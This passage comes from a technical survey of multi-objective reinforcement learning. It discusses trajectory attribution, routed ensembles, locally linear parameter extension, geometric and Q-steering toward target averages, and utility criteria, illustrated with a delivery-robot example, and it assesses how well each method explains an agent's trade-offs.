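The weights may not belong in the score. If a removal cuts both returns by 40%, the balance between the objectives stays the same, but weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a score of 0.2. Cuts of 30% and 10% change the balance, yet the score with the same weights is 0. The unweighted difference handles both cases correctly, so the HalfCheetah scores, which use it, may be more useful.

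### How closely the copies match the expert

The method explains the copies, so it explains the expert only as far as the full copy behaves like it. The returns show how far apart they are:

| Robot, weights and objective | Expert | Full copy | Copies without one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, equal weights, speed | 1,975 | 1,781 | 1,273 to 2,387 |
| Ant, equal weights, x-axis | 2,066 | 1,713 | 1,474 to 1,872 |
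| Swimmer, 0.25 on speed, speed | 51.3 | 69.8 | 50.3 to 85.6 |

In HalfCheetah, each removal changes the speed return by at least 425, more than twice the gap of 194 between the expert and the full copy. In Ant, the gap is 353, and no removal changes the return by more than 239.

The Swimmer results are the most doubtful. Clusters 3 and 5 have the highest scores at these weights. The copy's speed return is 50.3 without cluster 3 and 51.1 without cluster 5, both much closer to the expert's 51.3 than the full copy's 69.8. It would be odd if leaving out an important behaviour made the copy a better imitation. More likely, copies vary this much by chance.

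The tables give one result per copy, with no spread over repeated training, so they don't show whether a change is larger than the variation between training runs. Training the full copy ten times from different random starting points would measure that variation. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the copies differ from the expert and that the method already takes a lot of computation, since each cluster needs its own network.

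A simple baseline is to average the speed and energy rewards within each cluster. The recordings already contain the reward at every step, so this requires no training and much less computation. It would probably have been enough to identify the slow hops. Retraining is worth the extra computation when a behaviour affects what happens later. If the delivery robot slows down before a blind corner, those segments score poorly on time, but without them the robot might hit a trolley and lose several minutes.

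### Behaviours that can replace each other

Removing one behaviour at a time can miss behaviours that have the same effect. Suppose the delivery robot slows down at corners and also keeps to the right. With either habit it has 0.1 collisions per trip, and with neither it has 0.8. Removing just one habit doesn't change the collision rate, so both seem useless. Something similar may have happened with HalfCheetah at a weight of 0.75 on speed, where removing any one of its six clusters changed neither return by more than 5%.

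*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* addresses this problem by estimating the effect of removing many different combinations. Let $\mathcal{V}(S)$ be the expected weighted return, averaged over the weights people might want, of a policy trained on a subset $S$ of the recorded runs. Removing run $t$ alone gives the leave-one-out score

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \mathcal{V}(\text{all}) - \mathcal{V}(\text{all except } t)$$

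The method instead samples $n$ subsets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, estimates the performance of each, and fits a model that predicts the performance of any other subset:

$$g(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma \|S_i - S\|^2\right)$$

Each subset is a row of ones and zeros, so $\|S_i - S\|^2$ is the number of runs in one subset but not the other. The prediction therefore depends mainly on the sampled subsets most similar to $S$. The constant $\gamma$ determines how quickly a sampled subset's influence falls as this number grows. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, finds the $\alpha_i$.

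This model can represent two behaviours that substitute for each other, which a model that adds up a fixed contribution from each run cannot. A program can then score a behaviour by its average result over many combinations of behaviours. If the delivery robot slows down, it has 0.1 collisions whether or not it keeps to the right. If it doesn't slow down, it has 0.1 collisions when it keeps to the right and 0.8 when it doesn't, an average of 0.45. Slowing down therefore gets credit for preventing 0.35 collisions, whereas leave-one-out gave it none.

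Training a policy on every sampled subset would take far too long, so the program trains once on the full set. It then estimates the policy that each subset would have produced, using gradients, which describe how small changes to the network would affect its actions. The error was about 2% or less when the network's parameters changed by up to 1%, and rose to around 10% for changes of up to 5%. Leaving out a common behaviour might well change the parameters by more than 5%.

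The researchers report that the model improved the correlation between predicted and actual effects by 50%. That figure matches the average gain over a linear model on two benchmarks, but the linear model wasn't always the strongest competitor. On MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks, the rank correlation was 0.80, against 0.71 for the best alternative, and on a set of grid-world tasks it was 0.41 against 0.37. The gain was large only in an environment built to contain interactions, where it was 0.91 against 0.16. So the model finds strong interactions, but the evidence that interactions matter in ordinary tasks is weaker.

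Those tests also removed whole tasks or objectives from training rather than individual runs. The researchers used the results to choose which tasks to train on together, not to explain a policy to its developer. Because $\mathcal{V}$ combines the objectives into one number, it can't show that a behaviour helps speed but harms energy saving, so a developer would have to fit a separate model for each objective.

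### How much the best behaviour changes with the weights

The same work proposes a measure of conflict between objectives. It assumes that a small number $K$ of basis policies is enough to represent the best behaviour at any weights, and measures how differently they behave. Let $d_h^k(s,a)$ be the probability that basis policy $k$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\bar d_h$ be the average over all $K$ policies. The objective conflict coefficient is

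$$\Gamma = \max_h \max_k \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(d_h^k(s,a) - \bar d_h(s,a)\right)^2}{\bar d_h(s,a)}$$

Suppose the basis policies are routes A and C, which share a corridor and then separate. In the corridor both robots do the same thing, so the sum is 0. After the junction, the sum for route A has one term for A's position, $(1-0.5)^2/0.5 = 0.5$, and an equal term for C's, so the sum is 1. $\Gamma$ is the largest sum over all steps, so it is also 1. This is the maximum for two policies because $\Gamma$ cannot exceed $K-1$.

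The coefficient would be 1 even if the routes differed only in the last metre. It would also be 1 at any step where two robots on the same route were in different places because one was slower. It measures whether behaviour differs at some point, but not how much anyone gains or loses from the difference.

$\Gamma$ is used mainly in a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning because it doesn't yet use the best policy for each set of weights. The bound grows with $\sqrt{1+\Gamma}$, so conflict between two basis policies can increase it by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In one experiment, moving two goals further apart raised $\Gamma$ from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00, while the regret saved by keeping separate policies rose from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36.0. The last step raised $\Gamma$ by about a third but the saving about sixfold, so conflict as $\Gamma$ measures it can't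 fully explain the saving. A robot heading for the wrong goal probably also loses more reward when the goals are further apart.

The routed ensemble algorithm trains a few policies side by side. It assigns each run to the policy with the highest expected weighted reward, then updates each policy using only the runs assigned to it. For given weights, the agent uses the policy with the highest weighted total. With linear weights, no random mixture of the policies can achieve a higher total.

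This structure should be easier to explain than a single preference-conditioned network, because a developer can watch every policy and calculate the weights at which the agent switches between them. An ensemble for the delivery robot would contain routes A and C and switch between them at $k = 7.14$. It would never use route B, for the same reason that no linear planner does.

The researchers tried ensembles of two to five policies and got the best results with three for HalfCheetah and for a one-legged hopper. But a few policies may not represent all the best behaviour. When the hopper's best policies were expressed as mixtures of three basis policies, the average error was 0.443, and with fifteen it was still 0.231. The researchers acknowledge that their regret bounds don't directly apply to this algorithm.

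### Building the link into training

Where behaviour changes gradually with the weights, a developer could train policies so that the change is easy to follow. Xia and Herrmann (2025), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this by linking a network's parameters to its value vector. If $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $\mathbf{V}(\theta)$ is the value vector of the resulting policy, they look for regions where

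$$\mathbf{V}(\theta + \Delta\theta) - \mathbf{V}(\theta) = h(\Delta\theta)$$

for small changes $\Delta\theta$. The same change in parameters then has the same effect on the objectives wherever in the region it starts.

Their algorithm, LLE-MORL (for "locally linear extension"), begins by training several base policies at evenly spaced weights. It then continues training each of them, except the last, for a short time under different weights. If this moves the parameters from $\theta_w$ to $\theta_{w'}$, the difference is a direction that the program can follow without further training:

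$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{w'} - \theta_w, \qquad \theta_\alpha = \theta_w + \alpha\,\Delta\theta, \qquad w_\alpha = w + \alpha\,(w' - w)$$

The program tries many values of $\alpha$, including negative ones, and discards dominated policies. Finally, it briefly trains the remaining policies under their matching weights $w_\alpha$.

The effects of the short retraining should scale roughly with $\alpha$. If the retraining gained 200 points of speed and lost 100 of energy saving, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 should gain about 100 and lose about 50. A developer can't use $\alpha$ this way between networks from separate training runs. In a test with Swimmer, Xia and Herrmann trained two networks independently under different weights, then briefly retrained the first under the second's weights. The retrained network's returns moved close to those of the second network, but its parameters stayed close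 to the first's. Two networks can therefore have similar returns and very different parameters, and only the short retraining gives a direction in parameter space whose effect a developer can interpret.

If $h$ is continuous, the definition requires it to be linear, because $h$ doesn't depend on the starting point and so the effects of two small changes must add up. The value vectors for different settings of $\alpha$ would then lie on a straight line, and with linear weights no policy between the ends could beat both end policies. The curved front that Xia and Herrmann show in one example therefore depends on the link between $\alpha$ and the value vector being only approximately linear.

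Far enough along the direction, the policies become dominated. Xia and Herrmann interpret this boundary as a sign that a qualitatively different type of policy is best beyond it. In one of their examples, the short retraining itself jumped to a different branch of solutions. Route choice would probably cause such jumps often. There is no corridor halfway between A and C, so at some setting of $\alpha$ the delivery robot would turn left instead of right, and its values would jump from C's to A's. Adjusting $\alpha$ suits gradual changes such as driving speed.

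Xia and Herrmann tested the method on Swimmer, the hopper and Ant, with two objectives each. They measured hypervolume, the area of objective space that the discovered policies dominate, measured from a fixed, poor reference point. After a million training steps, LLE-MORL had the largest hypervolume on all three, though on Ant it was only 2.51 against 2.44 for the best competitor. Without the final round of training, it still reached 96% to 99% of its full hypervolume. This supports the idea that the directions lead to good policies, although the base policies alone would cover part of that area.

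These experiments measured the quality of the front and did not involve users. The developer can use the dial to find out that a higher $\alpha$ trades energy for speed, but she still has to watch the robot to answer her original question of whether it takes longer strides or more of them. Xia and Herrmann expect the link to become harder to interpret with more than two objectives.

### The lack of a common test

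It is hard to tell which of these methods explains a policy best. Researchers have run TREX, the routed ensemble and LLE-MORL on versions of Ant, but they measured changes in return, the size of the front and the accuracy of predicted effects, none of which measures how good an explanation is. In the research plan *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rosero (2025), a co-author of TREX, lists benchmarks and standard quality measures among the things the field still has to develop.

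He doubts that measures for single-objective agents will apply directly to multi-objective ones. One such measure is coverage, roughly how much of an agent's behaviour an explanation accounts for. He says it isn't clear whether researchers should assess coverage separately for states and for objectives. An explanation of the delivery robot might apply at every junction but mention only collisions, so its coverage would be complete for states but very incomplete for objectives.

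A useful benchmark would include agents for which the right answer is known in advance. The environment with built-in interactions partly does this, because its designers knew which combinations mattered. To test TREX, researchers could build a runner whose speed comes from a single programmed movement, record it, and check whether removing that movement's cluster affects speed the most. Adding a second movement that can replace the first would show how often removing clusters one at a time misses both.

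## Steering an agent to a chosen trade-off, and explaining what it then does

Once people have agreed on a trade-off, the agent has to carry it out, and sometimes no single policy can. Suppose the building manager wants deliveries to average at most 8 minutes and at most 0.4 collisions. Route A has too many collisions, route C takes too long, and route B takes 8 minutes but has 0.5 collisions. If the robot takes A on two trips out of five and C on the other three, its averages are

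$$\frac{2 \times 5 + 3 \times 10}{5} = 8 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.1}{5} = 0.38 \text{ collisions}$$

This meets both limits, and it beats B on collisions without taking longer.

The robot could produce this mixture by choosing a route at random before each trip, with a 40% chance of A. But in about a third of ten-trip periods, it would take A either at most twice, for an average time of 9 minutes or more, or at least six times, for an average of 7 minutes or less. A robot with a non-stationary policy, which remembers its past trips, can correct these deviations.

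### Moving the average towards a target

Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general method for this, known as geometric steering. The user specifies a target set $T$, such as all pairs of averages within the manager's two limits. The agent keeps track of its average reward vector so far:

$$\hat{m}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\tau=0}^{n-1} m_\tau$$

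If this average is at a point $x$ outside the target, the agent finds the closest point $C_x$ in $T$ and the direction that leads there:

$$u_x = \frac{C_x - x}{\|C_x - x\|}$$

It then scores each reward vector $m$ by $m \cdot u_x$, which measures progress in that direction, and follows a policy that does well on this score. The method works if the agent always has a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$(\phi(\pi) - C_x)\cdot u_x \geq 0$$

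where $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward vector. The new rewards then lie, on average, at least as far in the direction $u_x$ as the edge of the target does, so they pull the overall average towards it. Mannor and Shimkin prove that the average converges to the target set under this condition. Their version also allows for other agents that behave unpredictably, in which case the inequality has to hold whatever those agents do.

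Mannor and Shimkin's agent reconsiders its direction only in a recurrent state, one it is sure to return to. For the delivery robot, this could be the mail room where every trip starts. An agent that changed policy at every step might turn back halfway along each route.

The table shows the robot's first week, assuming that it takes C whenever it has no record yet or its averages meet both limits. The collision figures are expected values, to keep the numbers simple.

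| Day | Averages before the trip | What exceeds the target | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | – | C |
| Tuesday | 10 minutes, 0.10 collisions | Time | A |
| Wednesday | 7.5 minutes, 0.45 collisions | Collisions | C |
| Thursday | 8.3 minutes, 0.33 collisions | Time | A |
| Friday | 7.5 minutes, 0.45 collisions | Collisions | C |

By Friday evening the averages are 8 minutes and 0.38 collisions.

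When both averages are too high, the direction depends on the units. Suppose they exceed the target by 1 minute and 0.1 collisions. The direction is then almost entirely towards less time, so the robot takes A. If the program first multiplies collisions by ten, the two excesses are equal and the robot takes C. This is fairly harmless if the target is achievable, because the average gets there either way. If the target is out of reach, the robot can only get as close as possible, and what counts as close depends on the units, so the manager needs an exchange rate between minutes and collisions after all.

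An agent that doesn't know its environment also has to learn a policy for each direction, and there are infinitely many directions. Mannor and Shimkin show that a finite number is enough if the average only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target. With $k$ objectives and rewards no larger than $M$, the agent needs at most $C(2M/\varepsilon)^k$ directions, where $C$ is a constant that depends on $k$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by 4 for two objectives and by 64 for six. One of their algorithms trains a separate learner for every direction, while another takes one direction at a time and keeps it fixed long enough to learn.

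In *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process*, Misra, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025) replace the parallel learners with one. The algorithm updates the direction each time the agent returns to the recurrent state, and between visits it improves a single policy by taking gradient steps on the score for that direction. The method can also handle continuous states, which the original could not, but it still depends on a recurrent state. Misra et al. prove that the average converges to the target and give one numerical example, so the method's performance on large problems is unknown.

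### w-steering and Q-steering

Many agents have no obvious recurrent state, meaning one they keep returning to. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms that switch among a set of deterministic base policies. The first, w-steering, adapts the earlier approach directly, so the designer has to know which states are recurrent. Q-steering removes this requirement.

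The letter $w$ usually stands for weights and $Q$ for the values of actions, and the two could give the delivery robot different rules. Under a rule based on weights, the robot turns the direction into weights for today's trip and takes the route that scores best under them. Under a rule based on values, it predicts the averages after each route and takes the route that brings them closest to the target. An agent has value estimates in every state, so it can apply the second rule anywhere, including halfway through a trip.

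Both algorithms did well when Vamplew and colleagues told the agent which states were recurrent, but Q-steering did substantially better than the other algorithm when they didn't. Their longer study, *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017), reports that both algorithms also performed substantially better than stationary deterministic policies. In one of its tasks, the agent controls the battery of a home with solar panels.

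The 2017 study also demonstrated Q-steering as an interactive tool. A person sees a picture of the Pareto front and moves the agent's target point while the agent is still learning. She can therefore specify the outcome she wants, such as 8 minutes and 0.4 collisions, without guessing which weights would produce it. The method in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) is also interactive, and learns a single policy that suits the user.

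The robot can steer using only supported base policies, so it never needs route B, even if the manager's target is exactly B's 8 minutes and 0.5 collisions.

### "Why A today?"

On the second Tuesday, the robot takes route A, and a recipient who saw it take C on Monday asks why. The weights can't answer her, because nobody set any. The answer is in the target and the robot's record:

> My deliveries should average at most 8 minutes and 0.4 collisions. The six so far have averaged 8.3 minutes, which is too slow, and 0.33 collisions, which is within the limit. Taking route A today should bring the averages to 7.9 minutes and 0.40 collisions. Route C would bring the average time to 8.6 minutes.

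This is a contrastive explanation with C as the foil. It differs from the earlier ones because the robot would have made the opposite choice on Wednesday between the same two routes, with the same times and collision risks. A template such as "the shorter time is worth the extra collisions" would be wrong on both days, since the robot assigns no fixed value to a collision.

The program does calculate weights of a kind. On Tuesday only the time is over the limit, so the steering direction gives time a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of 0. Reporting these weights would describe the calculation accurately, but it could mislead a developer into thinking that the robot ignores collisions, although it would take C the next morning if the collision average rose above 0.4.

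The explanation gets weaker as the record gets longer. After 500 trips, the choice between A and C changes the average time by only 0.01 minutes, yet someone on route A still faces 0.7 more expected collisions that day. Old trips also continue to affect the robot's choice. If a broken lift made the first 20 trips take 14 minutes each, the robot would need 40 trips on route A to bring the average down to 8, even if it ignored collisions. People in the corridor would face a higher risk of collision because of a lift that was repaired weeks ago. An average over the last 20 trips would avoid this, though the convergence proof covers the average over all trips.

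### Who waits and who gets bumped

The averages are exactly 8 minutes and 0.38 collisions every Friday evening, so the robot goes back to C on Monday and then alternates as it did in the first week. Someone who gets a parcel every Monday always waits 10 minutes, and someone who gets one every Tuesday always waits 5. The people who work along route A face almost all of the collisions.

The Monday recipient would struggle to notice this from the explanations. Each Monday she correctly learns that the averages are on target and that the robot has taken its safest route. She would need to see her own average next to the building's. A robot that chose its routes at random would control the averages less well, but would give her a 40% chance of the quick route every time.

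Another solution is to make each recipient's average waiting time a separate objective, with its own limit of 8 minutes. The robot would then have to take A on at least two-fifths of the Monday trips in the long run. This takes a lot of computation, since five recipients and the collisions make six objectives, and the bound on the number of directions grows with the sixth power of the required precision. It also doesn't help the people along route A, who complain that they bear the risk so that others get parcels sooner. A target set by the manager can't settle whether that is fair to them.

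Research on fairness between objectives gives another reason for an agent to remember the past. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that maximises Nash social welfare, which is based on the product of the rewards on all objectives and so is zero if any objective has received nothing. At each step it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a \; W\!\left(\mathbf{R}_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^t\, \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\right)$$

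where $W$ is the welfare function and $\mathbf{R}_{\text{so far}}$ is the discounted reward the agent has already collected in this run. In one example, the agent's choice determines which of $n$ objectives receives the final unit of reward. A policy that remembers which objective is still short can achieve an expected welfare of 1, while a stationary policy can't exceed $1/n$. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report that non-stationary and stochastic policies are fairer than stationary deterministic ones.

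Such an agent's actions can be explained in the same way as the robot's: it took this action because that objective had received the least so far. But the welfare agent balances objectives within one run, whereas the delivery robot balances them over many trips, so a person who gets only one of those trips may not benefit from the balance.

### The average outcome and the average utility

The mixture of A and C averages 8 minutes, which sounds acceptable to the recipient with the nine-minute deadline, but three of its five trips take 10 minutes and arrive too late. Whether the mixture suits her depends on when the utility function $u$ is applied to the rewards $\mathbf{r}_t$:

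$$\text{SER} = u\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\!\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average outcome. The expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of the utilities of the separate outcomes. For a weighted sum the two are equal, so the distinction matters only for nonlinear preferences. If the recipient loses 1 point per collision and 100 points for a late parcel, the results are:

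| | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Route B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mixture of A and C | −0.38 | −60.38 |

The manager is responsible for hundreds of deliveries and may reasonably use the first column, but the recipient should use the second. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has to weigh a cure against side effects and cares about her own result, not the average over all patients.

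Mannor and Shimkin illustrate steering with a room whose heater always makes it too hot and whose cooler always makes it too cold. A controller that alternates between them can keep the long-term average temperature in the desired range, but the room is never comfortable. For problems where single outcomes matter, they suggest adding an objective that equals 1 whenever the outcome is unacceptable and requiring its average to approach 0. This can't help in their room, where every temperature is unacceptable, but it works for the parcel.

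If late delivery becomes a third objective, A and B score 0 on it and C scores 1. Route B is now supported, because at 12 minutes per collision and 5 minutes per late delivery it has the lowest total, 14, compared with 14.6 for A and 16.2 for C. Nonlinear preferences therefore don't always require a nonlinear formula, as long as somebody has identified the deadline and made it an objective. The robot can also tell the recipient that it rejected C for being late, which it couldn't do when it only counted minutes.

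### Why learning agents miss the best policy on average

Even when the average outcome is the right criterion, common learning methods may not find the best policy. Ding and colleagues studied this in Space Traders, a small problem in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. For each flight, the ship can take an indirect route, which is slow and safe, take a direct route, which is quicker but fails 10% of the time, or teleport, which takes no time but fails 15% of the time. The goal is to find the policy with the lowest average time among those that complete the round trip at least 88% of the time.

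With two flights and three options, there are nine deterministic policies. The table shows five of them, with the time of a successful trip worked out from the published figures.

| Flight out, flight back | Chance of success | Average time | Time if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 1.00 | 22 | 22 |
| Indirect, direct | 0.90 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Direct, indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 | 16 |
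| Direct, direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | 14 |
| Teleport, indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | 10 |

The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. Ding and colleagues ran multi-objective Q-learning 20 times, for 20,000 trips each. One run ended with this policy, and 13 ended with the reverse order, going out indirectly and returning directly. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which makes the value estimates less noisy, all 20 runs ended with the reverse order.

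The agent makes its mistake at planet B, where it always chooses the direct flight home because it is quicker than the indirect one and its 90% chance of success is above 88%. But if the ship also flew out directly, one trip in ten has already failed by then, so a direct return lowers the overall chance of success to 81%. The agent can't account for those earlier failures because it uses only the values at B and the rewards expected up to that point, and the failed trips never reach B. Since it will always return directly, only the indirect flight out keeps the overall success rate above 88%.

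The agent's explanations would sound convincing. If someone asked why it flew out indirectly, it could answer that a direct flight would lower its chance of success from 90% to 81%. This is correct if the agent will fly back directly, but it leaves out that changing both flights would save 5.4 units of time on average with no loss of safety. The comparison changes one action and keeps the rest of the policy fixed, as it did for the robot that turned back after half a minute.

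Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, all with the reduced learning rate:

- They changed the rewards so that a failure counted as −1 instead of 0. The agent then arrived at B with a record of the risk it had taken, and it found the best policy in all 20 runs. When they added an extra stop that delayed the failure until after the direct choice, it went back to the wrong policy.
- They gave the agent statistics about all its trips, including those that never reached B. It succeeded in all 20 runs on the original problem, but failed in a variant where the reverse order was best, partly because its statistics included exploratory trips.
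- They made the agent commit to one of the nine complete policies before each trip. It found the best policy in all but one run across every variant. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so this can't work in a large problem.

Noisy estimates also cause mistakes. With a constant learning rate, even the agent that committed to complete policies often chose the wrong one. In one run, the direct-direct policy succeeded several times in a row by luck and briefly appeared to meet the 88% limit. Noise matters less with a weighted sum, because an error of $\epsilon$ in a score can make the chosen policy worse than the best one by at most about $\epsilon$. With a hard limit, a small error can make an unacceptable policy look ideal, so an explanation should show how far an estimate is above the limit and how uncertain it is.

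These results apply to an agent that must use a single deterministic policy. Ding and colleagues note that if mixtures are acceptable, an agent can learn supported policies with linear weights and combine them. The gain is large in Space Traders. A ship that teleports out and returns indirectly on four out of five trips, and flies indirectly both ways on the fifth, succeeds 88% of the time and averages 11.2 units. The best deterministic policy, which is unsupported like route B, averages 14.5. Ding and colleagues also recommend trying policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy as a whole and so don't make a separate decision at B.

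### When the value vector describes no actual trip

The figure of 14.5 units would itself mislead a passenger, because no trip takes exactly that time. A direct flight out and an indirect return take 16 units if all goes well, and 1 unit if the ship is lost on the way out. The average also counts an early loss as time saved. The best policy is 5.4 units quicker on average than the reverse order, but only 3.6 of those units come from quicker successful trips. The other 1.8, a third of the advantage, come from failed trips ending after 1 unit instead of 19.

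*Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) uses separate symbols for the return of a single run, which is random, and the value, which is its expectation. A display for users could also separate the two. For the ship, it would show the chance of success and the time a successful trip takes. For the steering robot, it would show the recipient two possible waiting times and how often each occurs. When outcomes vary a lot, the expected values reported by explanations in earlier sections, including the contrasts between complete policies, are right for someone who bears the average, such as the manager, but can be wrong for anyone who makes one trip.

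### Stating an order of priority

*Conciliator Steering* (Pyykölä, Bochenina and Ruotsalainen, 2024) presents an algorithm for users who care about the outcome of each run, so it uses the ESR criterion. The user ranks the objectives by priority instead of setting a target. The algorithm combines this ranking with a transfer of reward between objectives to look for the policy the user would prefer.

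An order of priority is easier to give than weights and allows a simple explanation, such as "I took C because you put safety first," but it contains less information. A strict order would send the delivery robot along C if collisions came first and along A if time came first, and neither order would select B. Two people who both put safety first could still disagree about whether to wait an extra hour to avoid one bump. The algorithm has to fill in what the order leaves out, and a complete explanation would have to include how it does this.

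Pyykölä and colleagues report that the algorithm found user-preferred policies in Deep Sea Treasure with simple interaction and negligible bias. The original version of that problem has no randomness. If their version has none either, a deterministic policy always produces the same outcome, so its average outcome is the same as each separate outcome, and the test can't show that the algorithm handles the difference between them. They also found that the algorithm used a fraction of the energy needed to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, which is little enough to rerun it whenever someone changes her mind.

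### One policy for every set of weights

In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained FP2 entirely on recorded runs of simulated robots. FP2 is a preference-conditioned policy, meaning that it takes the weights as an input. They trained it first on a large, uneven collection of recordings, then only on runs that achieved the best or nearly the best trade-offs in the data, to tie its behaviour more closely to the weights. A third stage can adapt the policy to a new robot with a few extra recordings. They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks in a benchmark of six robot environments, and good results for weights missing from the training data.

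FP2 generates a short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and changing it step by step. At each step, the network computes a direction of change twice, once with the user's preference $c$ and once without any preference ($\varnothing$), and combines them:

$$\tilde{v} = (1 - g)\, v(z_t, t \mid \varnothing) + g\, v(z_t, t \mid c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly formed sequence and $g$ is the strength of the guidance. With $g = 0$ the preference has no effect, with $g = 1$ the robot follows the preference as learned, and values above 1 exaggerate it. The same weights can therefore lead to different behaviour, so explaining why the robot moved as it did requires $g$ as well as the weights.

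Users can also write instructions such as "run economically", which is convenient. But Yang and colleagues generated the training descriptions from the weights with fixed templates, so the words contain no more information about the trade-off than the weights do. Someone who writes "economically" might mean less wear on the joints, and the network has no data from which to learn that.

Yang and colleagues define what it means for behaviour to be aligned with preferences. If the weights $\omega$ lie between $\omega_-$ and $\omega_+$ on every objective, the result should lie between the best results for those two:

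$$\omega_- \preceq \omega \preceq \omega_+ \;\Rightarrow\; y^*(\omega_-) \preceq \hat{y} \preceq y^*(\omega_+)$$

The idea is sensible, but the definition doesn't work as written. The weights in each set always sum to 1, so one set can't be lower than another on any objective without being higher on another. The condition on the left therefore holds only if all three sets are identical. They also suggest ordering results by Pareto dominance, but no point on the Pareto front dominates another.

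A usable test compares one objective at a time. Let $\mathbf{V}$ be the best value vector for weights $\mathbf{w}$, and let $\mathbf{V}'$ be the best after the weight on objective $i$ increases by $c$ while the other weights stay the same. Each is best under its own weights, so

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} \geq \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}', \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}' + cV_i' \geq \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} + cV_i$$

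Adding the two inequalities gives $V_i' \geq V_i$. (Rescaling the weights afterwards to sum to 1 doesn't change which policy is best.) Giving an objective more weight should therefore never make the expected result on it worse. If a network trained to maximise a weighted sum gets slower when the weight on speed is increased, the network is faulty, and its behaviour isn't evidence about the trade-off.

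### Whether changing the weights explains the behaviour

If a policy responds to its weights at once, people can change them to see what the agent would do if it had other priorities. Someone who lowers $k$ from 10 to 7 sees the robot switch from C to A, and learns that its choice depended on how much a collision counts. This is also the only method here that requires no template, diagram or list.

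But watching is an unreliable way to learn about rare events. Suppose she sees the robot take each route once. If collisions happen independently at the expected rates, there is a 48% chance that she sees no more collisions on A than on C, although A has eight times as many on average. She would learn more from the two expected values beside the dial than from the two trips. She would also need seven attempts to narrow down the threshold of 7.14 to within 0.1 by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10, whereas a program that knows the values of the routes can calculate it directly.

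Some questions can't be answered by adjusting the weights. The person with the nine-minute deadline could try every setting without finding out that the unsupported route B exists. The steering robot has no weights to adjust, but a recipient who asks it "Why A today?" could change the target or the record and see whether the robot would still take A.

Changing the weights explains how they affect behaviour if the rest of the situation stays the same and the person sees enough trips, or the averages, to tell a real change from chance. FP2 measured how good its policies were, not what people learned from adjusting the weights. A fair test would let one group adjust the weights, give another group the same policies with their values and thresholds written out, and then ask both to predict the robot's route under weights they hadn't tried.
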